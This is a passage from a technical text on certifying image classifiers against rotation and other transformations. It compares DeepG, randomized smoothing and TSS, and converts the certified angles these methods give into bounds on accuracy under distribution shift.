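Rotating an image by 15° twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it by 30° once. The rotated grid does not line up with the pixel grid, so software interpolates, usually by averaging the four nearest pixels. Two rounds of averaging blur the image more than one. Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame, and rotating back cannot recover them. Li and colleagues note that even a shift by whole pixels is not composable if the software fills the vacated edge with black.

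The proof then fails at the step that replaces T(T(x₁, θ), δ) with T(x₁, θ + δ). The random images around an upright picture and those around its rotated version may have no image in common, in which case the total variation distance between their distributions is 1 and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee.

The greedy bound does not have this problem, because its derivation never composes two movements. It uses only the fact that an input with certified radius r cannot be misclassified unless it moves by at least r. For rotations, the transport cost is the angle in degrees. If a verifier proves that the classifier labels an image correctly at every rotation of less than 12°, that image's radius is 12, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. So the task is to certify a range of angles for each image.

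### Certifying a range of angles

DeepG, an early method from Balunović and colleagues (2019), extends bound propagation. It bounds each pixel of the rotated image between two linear functions of the angle and passes these bounds through the network. The certificates are deterministic, but the method does not scale to large networks on ImageNet.

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) uses two nested majority votes. The inner vote adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, so it tolerates any pixel change up to some ℓ2 size E. The outer vote combines the inner vote's answers for the image rotated by many random angles.

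The link between the two is the interpolation error, the ℓ2 distance between the image rotated twice and the image rotated once by the total angle. If this error is at most E, the inner vote cannot tell the two images apart, and rotation behaves as if it were composable. The smoothing formula then gives a radius in degrees:

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p-\rho)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random angles, p is a lower bound on the correct label's share of the outer vote, and ρ is the chance that the interpolation error exceeds E. With σ = 30° and p − ρ = 0.8, the radius is about 25°.

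The error depends on the image, so Fischer and colleagues estimate a separate E for each test image. They draw random angles, bound the error for every rotation the adversary may choose, and set E slightly above the largest value. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 50 random angles takes about three minutes. For ImageNet they estimate the error only at sampled rotations, so those certificates formally cover random rotations but not necessarily the worst one.

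They also developed a stronger certificate for deployment, when the classifier sees only the rotated image. It computes the set of all original images that could have produced the rotated one and bounds the error over that set. The greedy bound doesn't need this certificate, because its radii belong to test images drawn from the original distribution.

Li and colleagues avoid random angles altogether in TSS. They use a classifier smoothed with ordinary pixel noise and certify a whole interval of angles in three steps:

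1. Rotate the image to a grid of angles covering the interval, and compute the ℓ2 radius of the smoothed classifier at each one.
2. Find an upper limit on the pixel distance from any rotation in the interval to the nearest image on the grid.
3. If that limit is below the smallest radius on the grid, the label is correct throughout the interval.

The second step has to cover infinitely many angles. Between neighbouring grid angles, Li and colleagues compute the pixel distance at a finer set of angles and add an allowance based on how fast the distance can change. For CIFAR-10 they describe 556 grid angles with 200 finer points per gap. The distance calculation takes under two seconds per image on average and doesn't involve the network, so the result can be reused for any model. Only the 556 grid images need smoothing, which takes much more computation. To deal with cropping, the classifier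 first blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle.

TSS certifies 63.6% of CIFAR-10 test images for all rotations up to 30° in either direction, compared with 10.6% for DeepG. On ImageNet it certifies 30.4% for the same range. However, the certified ImageNet network was not clearly more robust in practice than an undefended one. Under a random search for angles that cause errors, the certified network had 37.8% accuracy and the undefended network had 40.0%.

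In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024) certify robustness to changes in brightness, contrast, blur and other properties by bounding how fast the smoothed prediction can change with the transformation's parameters. They state that their method does not cover rotation, because it requires two successive transformations to equal a single one.

### From angles to accuracy

Suppose ten equally likely images have certified angles of 0°, 3°, 5°, 8°, 12°, 20°, 30°, 30°, 30° and 30°. If every image may rotate by at most 1°, accuracy is at least 90%. If the limit applies to the average rotation instead, the greedy bound assigns rotation to the images with the smallest certified angles first.

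| Average rotation | Total over ten images | Images that can fail | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 10° | 0°, 3°, 5° and a quarter of 8° | 67.5% |
| 2° | 20° | 0° to 8° and a third of 12° | 56.7% |
| 5° | 50° | 0° to 20° and a fifteenth of one 30° image | 39.3% |

A cap on the longest movement is realistic here because a loose camera mount may be unable to turn more than 5°. With that cap and an average rotation of 1°, the guarantee rises to 70%, the share of images certified beyond 5°. It is also easier to measure ε for rotations than for pixel distances, because a tilt sensor can record the angle of each photograph.

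Published results usually give certified accuracy for one range of angles per row, which is enough to calculate the single-threshold bound. The next table shows this bound for the figures Li and colleagues report on 500 test images from each collection. MNIST is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits.

| Images | Method | Certified range | Certified accuracy | ε = 1° | ε = 5° | ε = 10° |
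|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TSS | ±50° | 97.4% | 95.4% | 87.4% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepG | ±10° | 62.5% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSS | ±10° | 70.6% | 60.6% | 20.6% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSS | ±30° | 63.6% | 60.3% | 46.9% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet | TSS | ±30° | 30.4% | 27.1% | 13.7% | 0% |

With only 500 images, the allowance for sampling error at 99.9% confidence is about 7 points for the 63.6% row. Even so, the guarantee on CIFAR-10 is still meaningful at an average rotation of 5°. By contrast, the smoothed classifiers in the section on sampling error had already fallen below 30% at an average change of half a brightness step per pixel.

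The same conversion works for brightness. TSS certifies 70.0% of ImageNet images when every pixel shifts by the same amount, up to 40% of the full range. If the average shift is 10% of the range (about 25 steps out of 255), at most 25% of images can shift by more than 40%, so accuracy is at least 70% − 25% = 45%. A verifier working in pixel space would have to certify an ℓ2 distance of about 39 to cover the average shift.

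A single-sample classifier can also handle rotation if it borrows the inner vote of Fischer and colleagues, a step derived here. The classifier draws one random angle, rotates the input by it, and returns the inner vote's answer. For a clean example (x, y), let q(x, y) be the share of random angles at which the inner vote is right and tolerates a pixel change of size E. If someone has already rotated x by γ, the total angle shifts by γ, which lowers that share by at most ψ(|γ|). At the remaining angles, interpolation can change the answer only with probability ρ. Averaging over the shift as in Theorem 1 gives

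$$\text{accuracy under }Q\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_P[q]-\psi(\varepsilon)-\rho$$

provided no rotation exceeds the range for which E is valid.

The published angles are enough to evaluate this, because an image certified up to an angle r has q − ρ of at least Φ(r/σ). With σ = 30°, Fischer and colleagues certify 93% of MNIST images at 0°, 92% at 10°, 91% at 20°, 90% at 30° and 82% at 50°. The table compares the two guarantees for shifts that rotate no image by more than 50°, before accounting for sampling error.

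| Average rotation | Majority vote, greedy bound | One random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 5° | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| 10° | 67.4% | 73.5% |

As with pixel noise, the vote is better for small shifts and the randomized classifier is better for larger ones. The randomized classifier overtakes the vote at a larger shift than it does for pixel noise because few MNIST images have small certified angles. The classifier with one random rotation is still slow because each prediction requires a full inner vote.

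Because labels stay fixed, a very large certified angle can be undesirable here too. A digit classifier certified at every angle would still label a 6 as a 6 after a 180-degree rotation turned it into a 9.

### Changes outside the family

A transformation distance is infinite between an image and any altered version that the transformation cannot produce, however small the alteration. Changing one pixel of a rotated image makes its distance from the original infinite. Saving a recoloured image with 256 brightness levels per channel does the same, because the rounded file is not exactly T(x, θ) for any θ.

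The guarantees can be extended to changes outside the family in two ways. If at most a share η of the data changes in some other way, the model at worst misclassifies all of that share, so either guarantee drops by at most η. This handles rare exceptions but not rounding, which affects every image. The second way is to add a small pixel change to the family. Li and colleagues certify rotation together with a change in brightness and an ℓ2 change of up to 0.05, which is slightly less than the change of about 0.06 that rounding typically makes to a CIFAR-10 image.

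Combining transformations requires a joint parameter space and a way to weigh one change against another, such as how many degrees of rotation count as much as a 1% change in brightness. The limits of a certified box can set these weights. On CIFAR-10, TSS certifies 70.2% of images for rotations up to 10° together with brightness changes up to 10%. If the size of a change is the larger of its angle divided by 10° and its brightness change divided by 10%, every certified image has a radius of 1. Accuracy is then at least 70.2% − ε, where ε is the average size of the change. For example, if each photograph tilts by 2° and brightens by 2%, ε is 0.2 and the guarantee is 50.2%. If the pixel change of 0.05 is also allowed, the certified share falls to 64.2%.

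A combination of composable transformations is not always composable. Fischer and colleagues point out that a rotation followed by a translation, for example, is not additive in the joint parameters, because the order matters.

Larger families can also add more noise than the classifier can handle. Korzh and colleagues certify 46% of ImageNet images for brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with translations of up to 56 pixels, where TSS certifies 2%. For contrast changes of 20% with translations of up to 25 pixels, they certify 9%. They explain that the combined noise often pushes the correct label's share of the vote below one half, and their method certifies nothing below that threshold. A single-sample classifier has no such threshold, though Theorem 1 would apply only if the combination were composable.

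Their certificates can also cover regions of parameters that are not balls around zero, since a proof at one parameter value certifies the whole path leading to it. The greedy bound uses only the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the certified region.

Weather fits none of these families, because fog depends on how far away each object is and rain adds streaks that no global parameter describes. A new camera fits only partly. Its white balance is close to a set of channel gains, but its lens, sensor noise and sharpening are not, so the guarantee would hold only if the difference left after fitting the best gains were within the small pixel allowance. Li and colleagues found that their smoothed classifiers also withstood corruptions outside the certified family better than undefended ones, but they measured this on particular test sets and it is not a guarantee.

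Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the earlier version of their paper, they say their distances are "predefined non-learnable functions" that may not suit more sophisticated shifts such as perceptual changes, and they leave weather patterns, user preferences and facial expressions to future work. In the published version, they suggest adapting the certificates to learnable transformations. For their proof to work, a learned transformation would have to be composable, at least up to an error that can be bounded. The greedy bound would need only a verifier that can certify each image against every change below some size that the learned transformation can make.
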